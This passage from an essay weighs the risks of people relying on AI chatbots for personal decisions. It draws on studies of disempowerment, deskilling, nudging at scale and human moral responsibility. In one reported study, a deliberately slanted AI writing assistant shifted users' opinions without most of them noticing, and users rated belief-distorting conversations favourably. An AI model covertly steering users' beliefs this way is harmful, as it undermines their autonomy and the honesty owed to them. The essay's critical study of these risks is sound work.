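Sharma and colleagues measured the risk of three problems in conversations with AI: users handing over value judgements, users handing over personal decisions, and distortion of users' beliefs. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three, compared with under 1% in software development. Users gave conversations with this level of risk a thumbs-up more often than average, and such conversations became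 more common during 2025 in the feedback users submitted. The researchers don't know why they became more common, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

These figures are rough. Two of the four researchers worked for the company whose product they were studying. They report that the grading model came within one level of human graders over 95% of the time, which is not a very demanding test on a four-level scale. They also saw only single conversations. They found no confirmed case of someone adopting a value that wasn't their own, but a person whose values have changed may not come back to report it.

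Other experiments show that AI can change people's opinions without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that the researchers had slanted one way or the other. Both their essays and the opinions they reported afterwards shifted towards the assistant's view. Only 10% of writers noticed the slant when it matched what they already thought, and only 30% when it didn't.

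Even a wise and honest system would face the problem Carlsmith found with idealised selves. If a chatbot tells Ruth that craft should matter more to her than security, she can't check this the way she could check a pension rule. Several systems might agree only because they learned from similar text. She could still have a system help her examine her goals by asking, for example, what she would spend a higher salary on or what a good Sunday evening would be like. These questions can also steer her, although the grading scheme treats them as harmless because she supplies the answers. Someone who answers ten questions about money and one about music will probably end up thinking mainly about money.

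### Losing the skill to judge

Some objections to relying on AI would remain even if the systems were accurate and honest. One is that people lose skills they don't use. According to studies that Buijsman and colleagues review, financial professionals who relied on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work themselves. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool's help, but the students' comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers took the tool away.

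Some of this evidence is self-reported, and the study of students followed them only briefly. Losing a skill also isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that few people are worse off because satellite navigation has replaced steering by the stars. Buijsman and colleagues agree that a programmer may reasonably forget how to write some kinds of code if she produces better programs with AI. They are more worried about skills people need to govern themselves, such as noticing when a decision is going wrong.

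Lange thinks his account protects expertise because users have to stay alert for exceptions. That depends on whether they can stay alert when exceptions are rare. Buijsman and colleagues report that the more drivers trust a self-driving car, the more slowly they react when they have to take over. A more accurate system makes this problem worse because its user gets less practice. Ruth has little skill to lose in career decisions because she will make only a few, but she could lose much more if she asked a chatbot how to answer every awkward message from a friend.

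### Steering at scale

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries about what happens when millions of people make decisions with the help of a few AI systems. He starts with *nudges*, which change how options are presented without removing any, as when an employer enrols everyone in a pension but lets them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, suggests that AI could tailor them to each person. Uniform warning labels on sugary drinks, for instance, have little effect on people who lack self-control and annoy those who don't need them.

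Koralus replies that tailored nudges are harder to challenge. People can argue in public about a label they all see, but if you see a warning and your neighbour doesn't, you may never find out that anyone is steering either of you. He adds that people discover what they value partly by making decisions, so a system that filters their options may shape the standards by which they later judge it.

His main argument is about learning. Science and markets work well partly because many people try different things and others learn from the results. Suppose a widely used system correctly advises people that small craft workshops usually fail. Each user may be sensible to follow that advice, but fewer people will then open or join a workshop. If conditions change and workshops begin to do well, hardly anyone will find out, and the system will keep giving advice that is no longer right.

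Koralus would like AI systems to work more like Socrates, asking questions that help people reach their own conclusions. Someone choosing between forty pension funds may not want a dialogue, and Koralus accepts that people need help with the number of choices they face. His argument is stronger against having one dominant adviser than against AI advice in general. Several independent systems that gave different answers would preserve some of the variety he values.

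### Decisions a person should own

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that some decisions judges and doctors make about other people need a human being, even if AI would reach the same verdict. She thinks a defendant facing life in prison is owed more than the right sentence. Somebody who understands what it means to lose one's freedom for life should make the decision, stand behind it and feel its weight. A judge who only reads out a system's output treats the defendant as a case to process, gives up the judge's own responsibility, and may stop asking whether the law itself is just.

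Susienka doubts that letting an AI system recommend and a person approve is a workable compromise, because people under pressure tend to go along with the recommendation. Buijsman and colleagues describe an American system, NarxCare, that estimates whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted. Doctors can formally overrule it, but those who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences.

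Many patients would reject Susienka's priorities. If software finds the right treatment in 95 cases out of 100 and a caring doctor finds it in 85, choosing the doctor means that ten more patients in every hundred miss the right treatment. A doctor's own prognosis also depends on what happened to earlier patients, which counts against Susienka's claim that statistics about similar people reveal nothing about an individual. Her argument is more convincing for sentencing than for diagnosis. Whether a patient has cancer is a matter of fact that the patient wants to know, whereas how many years a thief deserves is partly for a community to decide, and its members may reasonably want one of their own to answer for the decision.

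Ruth's choice mostly concerns her own life, so she doesn't owe anyone else a decision of this kind, except perhaps her children. If they later ask why the family had less money, "the computer recommended it" would be a poor answer, even if the recommendation was good.

### Whether unaided judgement is any better

A defender of AI can reply that people's judgement was never free of outside influence. Sunstein argues that something always frames a choice, even if it is only a sunny day or a steep hill. Ruth's friend wants her in his workshop, her relatives have always stayed with one employer, and her list favours reasons that are easy to write down. If she rejects a chatbot because it might shape her judgement, these influences will remain. The chatbot might even correct some of them, for example by pointing out that her unease is not on her list.

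Koralus answers that framing makes little difference to many choices, and that a frame nobody designed differs from one built to serve somebody's purpose. For example, no planner chose the layout of an old town that grew street by street. The second point distinguishes a steep hill from a company that profits when people keep talking to its chatbot, but it doesn't distinguish the company from Ruth's friend, who also has a purpose.

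The defender is right that AI advice should be compared with the judgement people actually have, not with perfect judgement. A woman whose only other adviser is a controlling husband may judge much better with a chatbot than without it. But Ruth knows her friend well enough to allow for his interest in the workshop, whereas she may know nothing about how a company trained its model. A popular system can also repeat the same mistake to millions of people, while her friend's mistakes affect only a few.

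Ordinary influences also come from different sources, so they can partly correct each other. If Ruth, her sister and her friend all consult the same chatbot before they talk, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion, as when Omar's brother repeated what Omar had told him. Ruth can keep some independence by writing down her verdict before consulting it and asking her sister to do the same.
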